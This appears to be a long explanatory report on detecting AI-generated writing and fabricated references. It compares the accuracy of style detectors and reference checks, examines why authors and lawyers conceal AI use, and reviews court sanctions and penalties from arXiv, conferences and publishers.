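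The same detectors classified essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds almost perfectly. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), which reprints the study, reports that simplifying the word choice in those essays made the detectors flag more of them. This suggests that detectors wrongly flag essays because of low perplexity, since plain vocabulary is more predictable.

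Later results depend heavily on the detector. Schnell describes a study in which Jiang and colleagues built detectors for essays from a graduate admissions test and found no disadvantage for non-native writers. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 free detectors on 135,389 academic documents by non-native speakers, each in its original form and after professional editing. On texts from 2018 to 2022, Binoculars flagged 0.0% of the originals, while the simplest measures of predictability flagged between 99.8% and 100%. Editing by native speakers raised Fast-DetectGPT's false positive rate from 25.2% to 31.6% but lowered MAGE's from 16.7% to 7.6%. One author works for Wordvice, the editing company that supplied the documents.

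Liang's 61.3% false-positive rate therefore still applies to some detectors that anyone can download, but not to today's best ones. Park and colleagues did not test Pangram or GPTZero, and the large tests of those two did not report separate results for non-native writers. Both had very low overall false-positive rates in those tests, so their rates for non-native writers are unlikely to be much higher, unless the samples included few such writers.

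### Both methods at the same share of AI use

To compare the methods, suppose again that 20% of texts involve AI. The table uses rates that researchers have measured.

| Check | AI texts caught | Human texts wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram, rewritten abstracts (Nakajima and Mizuno) | about 66% | 0.02% | 99.9% |
| Pangram, Muse-Glimmer's rewrites only (Nakajima and Mizuno) | 20.2% | 0.02% | 99.6% |
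| GPTZero, general texts (Jabarian and Imas) | 98.6% | 0.7% | 97% |
| Originality.ai, plain prompts (Epoch AI) | 99.7% | 3.8% | 87% |
| Free classifier trained on GPT-2 (Jabarian and Imas) | 98.9% | 95% | 21% |
| Fabricated references (estimate from the *Lancet* audit) | 1.7% | 0.035% | 92% |

If 200 of 1,000 papers were written with AI, Pangram would flag about 132 of them and probably none of the other 800. The reference audit would find about three. Pangram's 0.02% false positive rate is based on a single flagged abstract, but even at 0.11%, the upper end of the margin of error, more than 99% of its flags would be correct.

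The free classifier flags almost every AI text, but it also flags almost every human text, so a flag from it is almost no evidence of AI authorship. How often a detector's flags are right also depends on the share of texts that are AI-written. If that share were 1% instead of 20%, only 58% of GPTZero's flags would be right, while about 97% of Pangram's still would be.

The rows measure slightly different things. The detector tests count texts that a model wrote or rewrote, but a fabricated reference may come from someone who used a model only for the bibliography. The 1.7% is also probably an underestimate.

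Detection rates are only part of the comparison:

| | Reference check | Style detector |
|---|---|---|
| What it tests | Whether the cited work exists | Whether the wording resembles machine writing |
| Detection rate | Very low, because most AI-assisted papers contain no false reference | From about 20% to nearly 100%, depending on the model and the kind of text |
| False positives | Very rare once a person has confirmed that the work does not exist, though automatic checkers flag many real works | 0% to 4% for commercial detectors, and up to 100% for some free ones |
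| Can the accused verify the finding? | Yes, by searching for the work or producing it | No, they can only run the text again or show how they wrote it |
| Is it a fault whatever the cause? | Yes, because the source does not exist | No, only if a rule limits AI writing |
| As models improve | Newer models invent fewer references, but more people use them | A new model can defeat a detector until its makers retrain it |

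GPTZero sells both style detectors and reference checkers. Its chief executive, Edward Tian, told Goldman that finding false references is a different class of problem because the result can be checked. An author wrongly accused of inventing a paper can disprove the accusation by sending a copy, but nothing in the text can disprove an accusation based on a style score.

### Using both together

The two methods detect different things, so results that seem to conflict may both be right. Pangram rated Druckenmiller's column 100% AI although it contained no invented source, while two style detectors did not flag Blanchard's Wired feature, which included an invented wedding officiant.

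The NeurIPS audit by Shmatko and colleagues gives both reference-check and writing-detector results for the same 51 papers. The published list marks two as likely AI-generated and 20 as likely a mix of human and AI text, and leaves 29 unmarked. The 22 marked papers roughly match Tian's estimate that about half were machine-written or showed heavy AI use.

In some of the unmarked papers, a model may have supplied only the references. The 29 unmarked papers include the one that cited "Mineclip" by mistake, but also one with 13 false references and another that credits a real title to "John Doe and Jane Smith". GPTZero's detector may have missed machine-written text in some of these papers. In the test by Karr and colleagues, it passed between half and two thirds of the abstracts that a model had polished. Some references may also have come from another paper or from Google Scholar.

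If a style detector doesn't flag a paper, the chance that a model wrote the text is lower, but not zero. Suppose a model wrote the text in half of the papers with fabricated references, and a detector misses a third of those texts. About one in four of the papers it doesn't flag would still be machine-written.

When a manuscript has both a false reference and a high detector score, the reference shows that the author did not check a source, which the score cannot show, and the score indicates that the AI use probably extended beyond the bibliography. An editor could use a detector to choose which manuscripts need a careful reference check and then act only on what the check finds. A paper with a low score should still get at least an automatic check, because an author can write the text unaided and paste in AI-generated references.

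Even a perfect detector would not show who had the ideas, which is usually what reviewers care about most. *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?* (Jessica, 2026), a post on a statistics blog, gives an example in which 40% of submissions come from people who do their own thinking and writing, 40% from people who leave most of both to AI, and 20% from people who have their own ideas but let AI write them up. Such a detector flags the last two groups, so two thirds of the flagged papers come from people who left most of the thinking to AI. If wrongly rejecting a good paper is twice as bad as letting a poor one through, rejecting every flagged paper does as much harm as good. A fabricated reference is more relevant to who did the thinking, because it shows directly that the author did not check part of the work.

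### Detector scores as evidence

NeurIPS has gone further than most institutions in acting on detector scores. For its 2026 position paper track, it required authors to write the text themselves and allowed AI only for light editing. The organisers first ran Pangram on 159 papers from a 2022 conference, before ChatGPT, and none scored 50% or higher. They then switched to smaller windows, which flag fewer papers, and rejected 178 submissions (18.4%).

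A score of 90% was enough for rejection without the usual right of appeal. A lower score was enough if there was other evidence. For example, 50% was enough if the authors had declared no AI use. Another 123 submissions scored between 80% and 90%, and their authors had to prove that they had followed the rule. They had to provide a version history with a draft from before the AI edits, and an analysis showing that the edits had added no new substance. NeurIPS argued that authors who use AI heavily should be responsible for documenting it. However, proving compliance is hard for someone who wrote the paper unaided and kept no drafts.

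Journals also use Pangram, usually alongside other tools. Nakajima and Mizuno report that *PNAS Nexus* lists it among the tools it uses to assess submissions. The American Association for Cancer Research ran it on tens of thousands of manuscripts and found probable AI text in 23% of the abstracts submitted in 2024, according to Slashdot's *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*. A few false positives hardly change an estimate for all submissions, but they matter much more when an editor uses a score to reject a particular paper. Jabarian and Imas suggest that institutions decide how many false accusations they can accept, then set the detector's threshold to stay below that limit. In their test, only Pangram could keep false positives to 0.5% or less without missing much more AI text.

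Universities differ in how they use detector scores, and leave much to the individual teacher. Turnitin, whose detector many of them use, claims a false positive rate below 1% per document and below 4% per sentence, according to *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026). The University of Kentucky warns in its guidance that detectors' accuracy varies widely and changes as new models appear, often within a single semester. Karr and colleagues recommend that universities treat a score as weak evidence and also look at drafts, revision histories and the student's explanation of the work.

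A teacher describes a stricter approach in *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don't Like It*. Pangram flagged none of 278 student responses from before ChatGPT, but 42% of a sample from autumn 2025. The following spring, the teacher told students that Pangram would check every response, gave zeros for AI-written work and referred students who lied about it to the conduct office. The flagged share fell to 6%. Some students presumably stopped using AI, though others may have learned to get past the detector.

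In the best-documented court cases, judges relied on the citations, drafts and sworn statements, and did not need a score from a style detector. A high score on a brief with accurate citations would not normally show that the lawyer had breached the duty to check.

A detector's score would also be difficult to defend as expert evidence. When American federal judges decide whether to admit such evidence, they consider the method's known error rate, among other things. A detector's error rate depends on its version, the genre of the text and the model that wrote it, and companies can retire a version within months. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), a review of language analysis as legal evidence, reports that detectors do poorly on short passages and on texts that mix human and machine sentences. Many disputed documents are mixed in this way, because a lawyer or student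 has often edited what the chatbot wrote.

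## Why authors hide their use of AI

Style detectors find machine-like wording in a large share of recent papers, but very few authors declare that they used a language model. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, searched the methods and acknowledgements of 75,172 papers published since 2023 for statements that AI had helped with the writing. They found 76, about one in a thousand. The study, published in *PNAS* in February 2026, covers 5,114 leading journals. By January 2025, about 70% of these journals had rules on AI, which nearly always required disclosure.

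The share of papers declaring AI use rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% two years later. He and Bu estimated from word patterns that AI was writing about 17% of the text by early 2025, roughly 40 times the disclosure rate. They interpret this as one declaration for every 40 papers that show signs of AI use. The ratio compares a share of text with a share of papers, but counting papers could only widen the gap. If AI wrote 17% of the text, at least 17% of papers of equal length must contain some of it.

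The study probably exaggerates the gap in other respects. Many journals ask for the declaration in a separate section before the reference list, where He and Bu may have missed it. Their estimate also cannot distinguish drafting from polishing, and some journals do not ask authors to declare light editing.

*AI Disclosure Without Accountability* (2026) also found that few articles explicitly disclosed AI use, but its much smaller sample of 80 recent articles cannot show whether the disclosure rate has risen since 2025.

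He and Bu suggest that authors may not disclose AI use because they do not know the rules, are unsure how much use they have to declare, or fear that editors and reviewers will doubt their originality. Times Higher Education put the last reason in its headline, *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026), but He and Bu did not ask any authors about their reasons, so they could not tell which matters most.

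In The Scholarly Kitchen's *Why Authors Aren't Disclosing AI Use* (2026), the owner of a company that edits and translates academic work reports that many researchers think of AI use as something like plagiarism, so they try to make it undetectable. His company gets more and more requests to "de-AI" texts. Other researchers, he says, know that publishers seldom check and take the risk. This evidence comes from one company's customers, who are probably more worried about detection than most authors.

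### What disclosure costs

Experiments suggest that authors are right to expect some loss of trust if they disclose using AI. Schilke and Reimann's *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025) compared trust in people who disclosed using AI for a task with trust in people who did not. The tasks ranged from communications to data analysis and art, and the people judged included supervisors, subordinates and professors. Disclosure consistently lowered trust across 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*.

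Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss to a lack of legitimacy, meaning that people think work done with AI falls short of how such work ought to be done. The loss was smaller, but still present, among participants who liked technology or thought AI was accurate. It may therefore shrink as people get used to AI, though the researchers say nobody yet knows whether it will.

Journalists have the same problem. Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) note in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* that newsrooms face growing calls to disclose their use of AI, while recent studies suggest that disclosure can reduce readers' trust.

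These experiments measure the trust that participants report, and lower reported trust does not necessarily lead to a rejected paper or a lost client. They also concern a single encounter, in which the participant knows little about the person besides the disclosure. An editor who has read a good manuscript, or a colleague of ten years, has much more evidence to judge the author by and may care less about the disclosure. The harm to a particular author is therefore probably small, but no one has measured the effect on careers.

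In *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*, an essay for the University of Arizona, two researchers write that their findings suggest being found out erodes trust even more than disclosing AI use does.

### The author's choice before publication

An author who has used AI without permission, or without being sure of it, can weigh the two risks. Let d be the cost of disclosing, L the extra loss if someone exposes the concealment, and p the chance of exposure. Hiding the use then costs p × L on average, so it is the cheaper choice as long as

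L/d < 1/p

Schilke and Reimann's results imply that L is larger than d, but authors are still better off hiding their AI use unless L is at least 1/p times d. The table calculates 1/p using rates from earlier sections.

| How exposure could happen | Chance of exposure (p) | How many times larger than d the loss L must be before disclosure pays |
|---|---|---|
| A style detector that catches two thirds of AI texts checks every paper | 66% | 1.5 |
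| A program checks the references of every paper | 1.7% | 59 |
| The same reference check, but publishers act on as few affected papers as they had after the *Lancet* audit | 0.03% | about 3,700 |

The 1.7% is the estimated share of AI-assisted papers with a detectable false reference, assuming that authors use AI in a fifth of papers. The last row multiplies it by 1.6%, the share of affected papers on which publishers had acted when the audit appeared. That share has probably risen since, but an author who considered only the risk from false references would still have little reason to declare AI use.

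L also covers less than it seems to, because an author who cites a nonexistent work is at fault whether or not the paper declares AI use. A declaration avoids only the damage from having hidden it. An author can also lower p almost to zero by looking up every reference before submission. The risk of exposure through a false reference therefore gives authors a good reason to check their bibliographies but hardly any reason to declare AI use. False references mostly expose authors who hid their use of AI and also didn't check their bibliographies.

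Few authors are likely to make this calculation, but it explains why fear of even mild stigma could be enough to keep the disclosure rate near zero.

Lawyers are more likely than academic authors to be caught, because opponents and judges look up citations. But lawyers often don't have to disclose AI use when they file. American federal appeals courts generally do not regulate how a lawyer produces a brief, as the Ninth Circuit noted in *LNU v. Blanche* (2026). A lawyer usually has to decide whether to hide AI use only when a judge asks where a false citation came from.

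### Concealment after exposure

Once a false citation has been exposed, a lawyer is much less likely to succeed in hiding its source, because the judge can keep asking about it. Some lawyers still try.

Elrod (2026), in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, describes a failed attempt to hide AI use. Elrod is chief judge of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. Her court found 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements in a reply brief signed by Heather Hersh, and ordered Hersh to explain how she had checked it. Hersh answered that she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases" and did not mention AI.

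The judges did not believe Hersh and sent her a list of questions. She then named several free legal websites and two AI products. The judges read the case summaries on the free sites and found none of the quotations there. When asked directly, Hersh admitted using AI, but only to organise her arguments and break up long paragraphs. The judges concluded that AI had drafted most or all of the brief. Elrod wrote that the court would probably have imposed a lighter penalty if Hersh had accepted responsibility.

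Hersh had a particular reason to be evasive. Eight months earlier, a magistrate judge in another case had found that she acted recklessly and warned her that similar conduct would probably cost her money.

In *LNU v. Blanche*, an asylum appeal, the lawyers could have admitted their mistake before the government noticed anything wrong with their brief. One of them, William Rounds, found two nonexistent cases while preparing for the hearing and told his colleague Mike Sethi, who had signed the brief. Sethi instead asked the court to correct "typographical errors". He replaced "Eduardo v. Garland" with *Udo v. Garland* and "Lay v. Holder" with *Lai v. Holder*, although the volume and page numbers also differed and neither real case supported the point.

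When the judges asked Rounds about AI at the hearing, he denied three times that anyone had used it, then conceded a few minutes later that it was "possible". Law graduates without a licence had written the brief, and no licensed lawyer had read the cases it cited. The judges inferred that the two men had chosen *Udo* and *Lai* to cover up where the errors came from.

The judges said they were not punishing the use of AI. They attributed the severity of the penalty to the repeated lack of candour, and wrote that an admission in the first motion might have brought a lighter one. The order also requires every lawyer at the firm, for two years, to state in each filing, under penalty of perjury, whether anyone used AI and which tool.

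*Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* was a dispute over a family winery in Oregon. The plaintiffs' three briefs contained 15 nonexistent cases and eight invented quotations. After the defendants pointed these out, the lead lawyer, Stephen Brigandi, refiled the argument without them. The judge, Mark Clarke, called this an attempted cover-up, according to the ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors*. The defendants believed that Brigandi's client, Joanne Couvrette, had probably produced the passages with AI. She and Brigandi never gave their own account, and Clarke wrote that their silence "speaks volumes".

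A month earlier, a different judge in the same federal district dealt with two false citations in a brief from the law firm Buchalter. David Bernstein, who drafted it, admitted that he had pasted parts into Microsoft Copilot to improve the writing and had not noticed that it inserted cases. The firm wrote off its fees for the document, blocked unapproved AI products on its computers and offered to donate $5,000 to a legal charity, according to the ABA Journal's *Buchalter escapes sanctions after associate who used AI for 'wordsmithing' takes blame*. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026), from the Washington State Bar Association's blog, compares the two Oregon cases as a lesson in being forthright.

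Colorado's *People v. Crabill* (2023) is an early case of a lawyer being disciplined over citations from ChatGPT. Zachariah Crabill learned before a hearing that cases he had taken from ChatGPT were wrong or fictitious, but he did not tell the judge or withdraw the motion. When the judge questioned the citations, he blamed a legal intern. He admitted the truth in a sworn statement six days later.

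Arleesha Wilson, whom the Supreme Court of Ohio suspended in November 2026, took longer to admit using AI. A federal judge ordered her to produce four cases that the city of Cleveland said did not exist, and she filed 1,395 pages of other decisions. When summoned to explain, she at first refused to concede that the cases did not exist and offered three others with different years or courts, or slightly different names. She admitted using AI only when the judge asked her directly, according to Court News Ohio.

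| Case | First response to the false citations | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| *People v. Crabill* (2023) | Blamed an intern | Suspension for a year and a day, of which he had to serve 90 days |
| Buchalter's brief (November 2025) | The drafter took the blame and named the tool | No formal sanction |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* (December 2025) | Refiled without the false material and gave no explanation | $15,500 fine and $94,704 of the other side's legal fees, and dismissal of the clients' claims |
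| *Fletcher v. Experian* (February 2026) | Blamed public versions of the cases | $2,500 |
| *LNU v. Blanche* (June 2026) | Blamed typing errors | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension from that court |
| Arleesha Wilson (November 2026) | Filed other cases | $7,500 from the federal court, then indefinite suspension in Ohio |

Vaquill AI's *Oregon AI Sanction* supplies the exact amounts for *Couvrette*, which the judge set in two orders in December 2025 and March 2026.

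The table does not isolate the effect of candour. Buchalter's brief had two false citations, while the *Couvrette* briefs cited 15 nonexistent cases and contained the invented quotations, so Judge Clarke had more to punish. He also dismissed the claims partly because Couvrette herself seemed to be involved. Wilson was suspended over five client matters, one of which led to a $625,000 malpractice judgment against her.

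The judges' own explanations are better evidence, since two appeals courts wrote that honesty would or might have reduced the penalty. The courts had a reason to emphasise this, because they wanted other lawyers to own up, but other cases also suggest that admission helps. beSpacific's *You won't believe the excuses lawyers have* reproduces an Ars Technica review of 23 cases, in many of which judges called prompt admission the simplest way to avoid or reduce a penalty. Law360's *Sanctions Imposed For Canceled Deposition But Not For Fake Case Citation* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal magistrate judge in California declined to punish a lawyer over an alleged AI citation because she had quickly corrected the brief.

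Judges consider more than candour. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the judge found that Rudy Renfer, a former federal prosecutor, had used AI to draft a brief with invented quotations and had not been candid about it. Renfer received only a public reprimand, because the affair had already damaged his career.

Some lawyers keep denying AI use even when the denial can hurt them more than the error, probably partly because an admission would reveal something worse. Rounds could not explain the brief honestly without revealing that no licensed lawyer had read the cases it cited. Saying nothing can also seem to work for a long time. According to Law & Crime, opposing lawyers told an Oregon lawyer named Ghiorso about nonexistent citations in April 2025, and he did not address them until judges questioned him in person seven months later.

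### When silence is not concealment

Many people who fail to declare AI use do not know about it or do not think it counts, so they are not hiding it. 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* collects the explanations that lawyers filed in dozens of cases. Most often the lawyers blamed an assistant. A Florida lawyer handling an appeal for free had hired a freelance paralegal to help with the brief. A lawyer in Hawaii had paid a colleague from New York to write one, and did not know whether that colleague had used AI. A Texas lawyer said that his law clerk had used AI without telling him.

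Such accounts are plausible. The unlicensed writers in *LNU* had probably used AI against their firm's policy, as Sethi and Rounds eventually conceded. But lawyers offer these explanations to judges who are deciding how to punish them, and the assistants they blame are often not there to reply. Crabill, for example, blamed an intern who had done nothing wrong.

Others used AI without knowing it, or without expecting it to change the content. Lawyers in Washington, DC, said they had researched with an AI product from LexisNexis and then run the brief through the editing programs Grammarly and ProWritingAid, once just to replace square brackets with round ones. They said they had not known that quotations had been added or that one of the cases did not exist. A Louisiana lawyer said she had checked her citations in Westlaw Precision without realising that it included AI. She could not show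 the court the search history, so nobody could confirm her account.

Bernstein's case at Buchalter is simpler, because he knew he was using AI but thought he was using it only for style. An academic who asks a chatbot to improve a paragraph may see no more need to mention it than to thank a copy editor.

Publishers' rules have not clarified when authors must disclose AI use. *Perceptions and Detection of AI Use in Manuscript Preparation for Academic Journals* (2023) lists disclosure as compulsory at *Science* and Elsevier in November 2023 but voluntary at Springer Nature and the JAMA Network, so an author could have had to disclose AI use to one journal but not another. Glynn, the librarian who collected papers with leftover chatbot text, objects to the exemption for "light editing" because nobody can say where light editing ends. Bradford reports in *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed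 AI Use* that Glynn wants publishers to remove the ambiguity.

The position is similar in law. Carla Wale, who directs the law library at the University of Washington, says in Michigan Public's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) that there is no consensus on the ethics of AI beyond making sure the work is correct.

Unclear rules can excuse an author for not mentioning AI, but not for answering a direct question falsely. Rounds told the judges he had ruled out AI because his firm banned it. They replied that he could not have known for a fact that nobody had used it, and that candour includes admitting uncertainty. He could have said from the start that someone else had written the brief and that he did not know how they had written it.

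## Rules, checks and penalties

Courts, publishers and newsrooms have responded to fabricated references with accuracy rules, AI disclosure rules, checks before publication, and penalties. The accuracy rules are the oldest, and they apply whichever tool the author used.

### A duty to verify, whatever the tool

The duty of reasonable inquiry in Rule 11 of the US federal civil rules is decades older than language models. It also applies to people without lawyers. An opponent who wants a penalty must first send the motion to the other side, and can file it only if the other side does not withdraw or correct the document within 21 days. A judge who raises the matter independently does not have to wait.

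The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies lawyers' existing duties to their use of AI. Lawyers may use language models but must review the output, and the amount of review needed depends on the tool and the task. But before filing anything in court, they must check the citations and correct any errors. The opinion isn't binding, though state regulators often follow the association's advice.

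Under *In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (Supreme Court of Florida, 2026), anyone who signs a court document from 15 June 2026 represents that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". Signers vouch for a document's other grounds only to the best of their knowledge and belief, but this clause has no such qualification. A lawyer who honestly trusted an assistant's research therefore seems to be in breach if a cited authority doesn't exist or is cited inaccurately. The judge must still give notice and a hearing before imposing a penalty, which can range from a reprimand to dismissal of the case.

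The NeurIPS main-track handbook (2026) lets authors prepare a paper with any tool, but makes them responsible for all of it, including the references, and treats hallucinated citations as a breach of the conference's code of conduct. The Associated Press told its journalists in 2023 to treat anything from a generative AI tool as unvetted source material.

These duties have not stopped the errors. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports 1,058 American cases in Charlotin's database at the start of June, and Vaquill counted 1,492 in the same database four months later. Lawyers and litigants were probably using AI more over that time, so the numbers might have grown even faster without Rule 11. Florida's rule is too new for anyone to have measured its effect.

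### Duties to disclose or certify

Other rules require authors to make a declaration about their use of AI. The federal trial court in Nebraska requires a lawyer filing a brief to certify either that no generative AI program helped to draft it or that a person verified everything the program produced, including the citations. The Fifth Circuit proposed a similar certificate in November 2023 but decided the following June not to adopt it. Without such a rule, the court still penalised Heather Hersh in 2026 for her invented quotations and evasive answers.

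Several Florida circuits had also required certificates. The state's Supreme Court called their orders reasonable but thought they had created a patchwork of obligations. On the day it changed the signature rule, it barred lower courts from requiring any disclosure or certification of AI use, though those courts may still warn people about the risks.

The signature rule has a practical advantage over a certificate because lawyers can check whether a case exists by opening it, but may not know whether they have used AI. The Louisiana lawyer who said she had not known that Westlaw Precision included AI would have wrongly certified, in good faith, that she had used none.

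Disclosure rules are common in publishing but have had little visible effect. He and Bu found an AI declaration in only about one paper in a thousand, although most of the journals they studied required one. Naddaf and Quill report that publishers also disagree about which uses authors must declare. NeurIPS, for example, exempts editing and basic help with code.

ICLR required authors to disclose any use of a language model. In practice, it enforced its AI policies largely by looking for machine-written peer reviews and for references to nonexistent publications. An author who hid AI use but cited only real works was unlikely to be caught.

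Newsroom rules are also weak without checks. King Features banned the undisclosed use of AI, but Marco Buscaglia's reading list still reached two newspapers because nobody checked the titles against a library catalogue.

### Checks before acceptance

The publisher Frontiers screens manuscripts with its own AI tool, which flags possible reference problems in about 5% of them. Frontiers' head of research integrity told Naddaf and Quill that not all of these are real. IOP Publishing, which specialises in physics, uses a checker from Grounded AI for all the journals it owns.

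ICLR 2026 is the best-documented example. GPTZero's program checked more than 700,000 references and flagged 9,000 of them, or 1.3%, for human review. Around 1,000 manuscripts contained flagged references. The conference rejected only 779 submissions without full review, for breaches of any kind, so at least a fifth of the flagged manuscripts must have been cleared by the human reviewers or withdrawn.

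Some false references still get past publishers' checks. Nature's news team worked with the company Grounded AI to sample more than 4,000 publications from 2025 by Elsevier, Sage, Springer Nature, Taylor & Francis and Wiley, publishers that all say they check references. The reporters then examined by hand the 100 publications that the company's program rated most suspicious. In 65 of them, at least one reference led to no work the reporters could find. Another 22 were false alarms, and 13 remained unclear. At least 1.6% of the sample had therefore passed the publishers' checks with an apparently nonexistent source.

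Grounded AI's checker flags about ten times as many references in submitted manuscripts as in published work, which suggests that publishers catch most of them. But the company sells the checker, and screening may not explain the whole difference, because editors reject many weak manuscripts for other reasons.

Publishers also differ in what they do with a confirmed case. Springer Nature told Nature that it withdraws the submission. Sage and Taylor & Francis may reject the manuscript or, if the conclusions are unaffected, ask for a revision. Wiley may ask the author to clarify minor problems. Johnston, who edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, does not let authors resubmit the work to the journal.

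Some search tools for researchers check references earlier, while they are writing the answer. Tay explains that the program can label each paper it retrieves, have the model cite papers by label, and use ordinary code to confirm that every label belongs to a retrieved paper. If one does not, the model has to try again. Tay tested 100 references from two such tools, Consensus and Undermind, with an automatic checker. It flagged seven as suspicious, but all seven were real. The test was small, but it suggests that researchers who use these tools will seldom cite an invented work, though they may still misrepresent a real one.

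Courts have no comparable screening step and still rely mainly on opposing lawyers, clerks and judges to catch fake citations. Legal databases try to limit the damage afterwards. According to UNC Law Library, Westlaw and Lexis at first copied the full text of the fake "Varghese" decision from Castel's ruling and linked the invented cases inside it to one another. They replaced the text with an image within days. Both now put a warning above rulings that discuss false citations, and Lexis had marked 889 by 5 June 2026. Courts have since cited *Mata* more than 260 times, but only one has cited "Varghese", while disciplining a lawyer.

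Topaz and colleagues recommended that publishers screen papers before peer review and go back over those already published, and that databases of research misconduct add a category for fabricated references, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. Publishers had acted on very few of the papers in the team's audit.

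### Penalties for the reference itself

In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced the best-known penalty in a post on X, whose wording FlowingData (2026) reproduces. arXiv bans authors for a year if their submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they left a language model's output unchecked. Dietterich's examples of such evidence include hallucinated references and leftover chatbot comments. After the ban, arXiv will post their papers only once a reputable peer-reviewed journal or conference has accepted them.

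A moderator must document the violation and someone at arXiv must confirm it, and the author can appeal, according to heise. In July Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, described a milder version of the penalty in CERN Courier (2026). Suspended authors can ask for reinstatement after the year, and arXiv requires peer-reviewed work only in some cases, typically for three submissions. It normally holds all co-authors responsible, unless someone added a name without that person's consent. For a collaboration of thousands, it leaves the main penalty to the collaboration.

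Sigurðsson's account largely answers the complaint in Economist Writing Every Day that the sanction amounts to a lifetime ban on posting working papers. But the rule is hard for authors to find, because it was announced on social media and explained in a magazine two months later.

AI conferences have rejected papers outright, and some have also punished breaches of rules on AI use:

| Venue | What it punished | Penalty |
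|---|---|---|
| ACL 2026 | References to works that do not exist | Rejection of more than 100 papers it had already accepted |
| ICLR 2026 | Nonexistent works and seriously wrong bibliographic details | Rejection of every confirmed paper (number not published) |
| NeurIPS 2026, position papers | Text that AI had largely written | Rejection of 178 submissions, and a demand for proof from the authors of 123 more |
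| ICML 2026 | Reviewers' breaches of the rules on AI use | Rejection of 497 papers submitted by 398 reviewers |

The ACL decision is the harshest towards authors, because their papers had already passed peer review and some may have booked travel. The organisers found the fabricated references during final checks, and experts confirmed by hand that the works did not exist. The authors can resubmit through the normal process. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains that the ICML penalty applied to researchers who had to review papers because they had submitted their own. ICLR also threatened to reject reviewers' own papers if their reviews contained hallucinated references.

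In August 2025, English Wikipedia's editors adopted a rule that lets an administrator delete an article at once if it shows clear signs that a language model wrote it and nobody reviewed it. Ordinary deletion usually takes a week of discussion. The signs include nonexistent references and leftover replies to the chatbot's user. *Footnotes that point to nothing* (2026), by Notabilias, a consultancy that drafts Wikipedia entries for clients, quotes guidance that puts the burden of proof on the editor who adds known machine-written material.

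Consultants risk a financial penalty only if a client can claim one. Deloitte repaid part of its fee to the Australian government, but only after negotiation. A contract could settle this in advance by requiring the consultant to guarantee that every cited source exists and to give a refund for any that does not.

The effect of these penalties is unknown. arXiv has not published how many authors it has suspended, or the share of papers with false references before and after May. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, almost twice as many as two years earlier, and that they generated almost 9,000 support tickets. On 1 October arXiv limited each author to two submissions a month, which Gault (2026) describes as the latest in a series of restrictions. It still received 42,000 new papers that month, according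 to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The total does not show whether the papers' references improved, but the new limit suggests that arXiv did not think the ban alone would be enough.

### Why false references are easier to punish

To enforce a rule against false references, an editor has to show that the cited work does not exist and that the accused signed the paper. Anyone can repeat the search for the work, and the author can end the case by producing it. To enforce a disclosure rule, an editor has to show that the author used a language model in a way the rule covers and did not declare it. Without an admission or a chat log, showing that the author used a model usually depends on a style detector.

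The number of papers flagged can depend heavily on the detector's settings. When Pangram checked position papers submitted to NeurIPS using its standard windows of 250 to 350 words, 42.7% scored 90% or more. With windows of about 100 words, 12.7% of the same papers did. The organisers chose the smaller windows to protect authors. They also conceded that authors who use AI responsibly are often indistinguishable from those who do not.

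ACL avoided having to prove AI use by rejecting papers with nonexistent references "whether human-authored or LLM-generated". arXiv penalizes authors for failing to check a language model's output, so a fabricated reference has to serve as evidence both that the author used a model and that nobody checked its output. About 8% of papers with a flagged reference involved no AI, according to the estimate from the *Lancet* audit. Searching for the references by hand would remove many of those papers, but not those whose author copied a false reference from another paper. This seldom matters in practice, since that author has not read the cited work either, but arXiv could cover this case by removing the mention of language models from its rule.

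### Objections to automatic penalties

The most common objection to penalties is that fabricated references can be honest mistakes. In *Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?* (Grove, 2026), Jim Miller, an economist at Smith College, compared a hallucinated reference to driving 3 mph over the limit. He said errors creep in because economics papers pass back and forth between many co-authors, and that citing a source for a claim it does not support does much more harm. David Sanders, a biologist at Purdue University, replied that authors who can't be bothered to check references cannot be trusted to check data either. In his view, even unintentional cases can justify retraction. Stephen Vainker, a teacher who has reported suspect references in education journals, called a one-year ban lenient.

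Miller is right that misrepresented sources can be worse, but that is a reason to check for both. His point about honest error is stronger. Topaz also thought that many of the false references in the *Lancet* audit were honest mistakes. Chris Graf, research-integrity director at Springer Nature, told *Nature* that some authors had documented how the fault arose, for example through a translation tool, and had shown that the rest of the paper was sound. The publisher corrects such papers. But Graf said that false references more often reflect wider problems with the content.

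A fixed one-year ban applies regardless of such differences, whereas a judge in Florida can stop at a reprimand. Venues also differ in what they penalize. ACL rejected papers for citing works that do not exist, while ICLR also counted "egregiously incorrect bibliographic information", which could include a reference to a real paper that a model had garbled. A sensible compromise would let authors correct a single corrupted reference and reserve bans for several invented ones or a false explanation.

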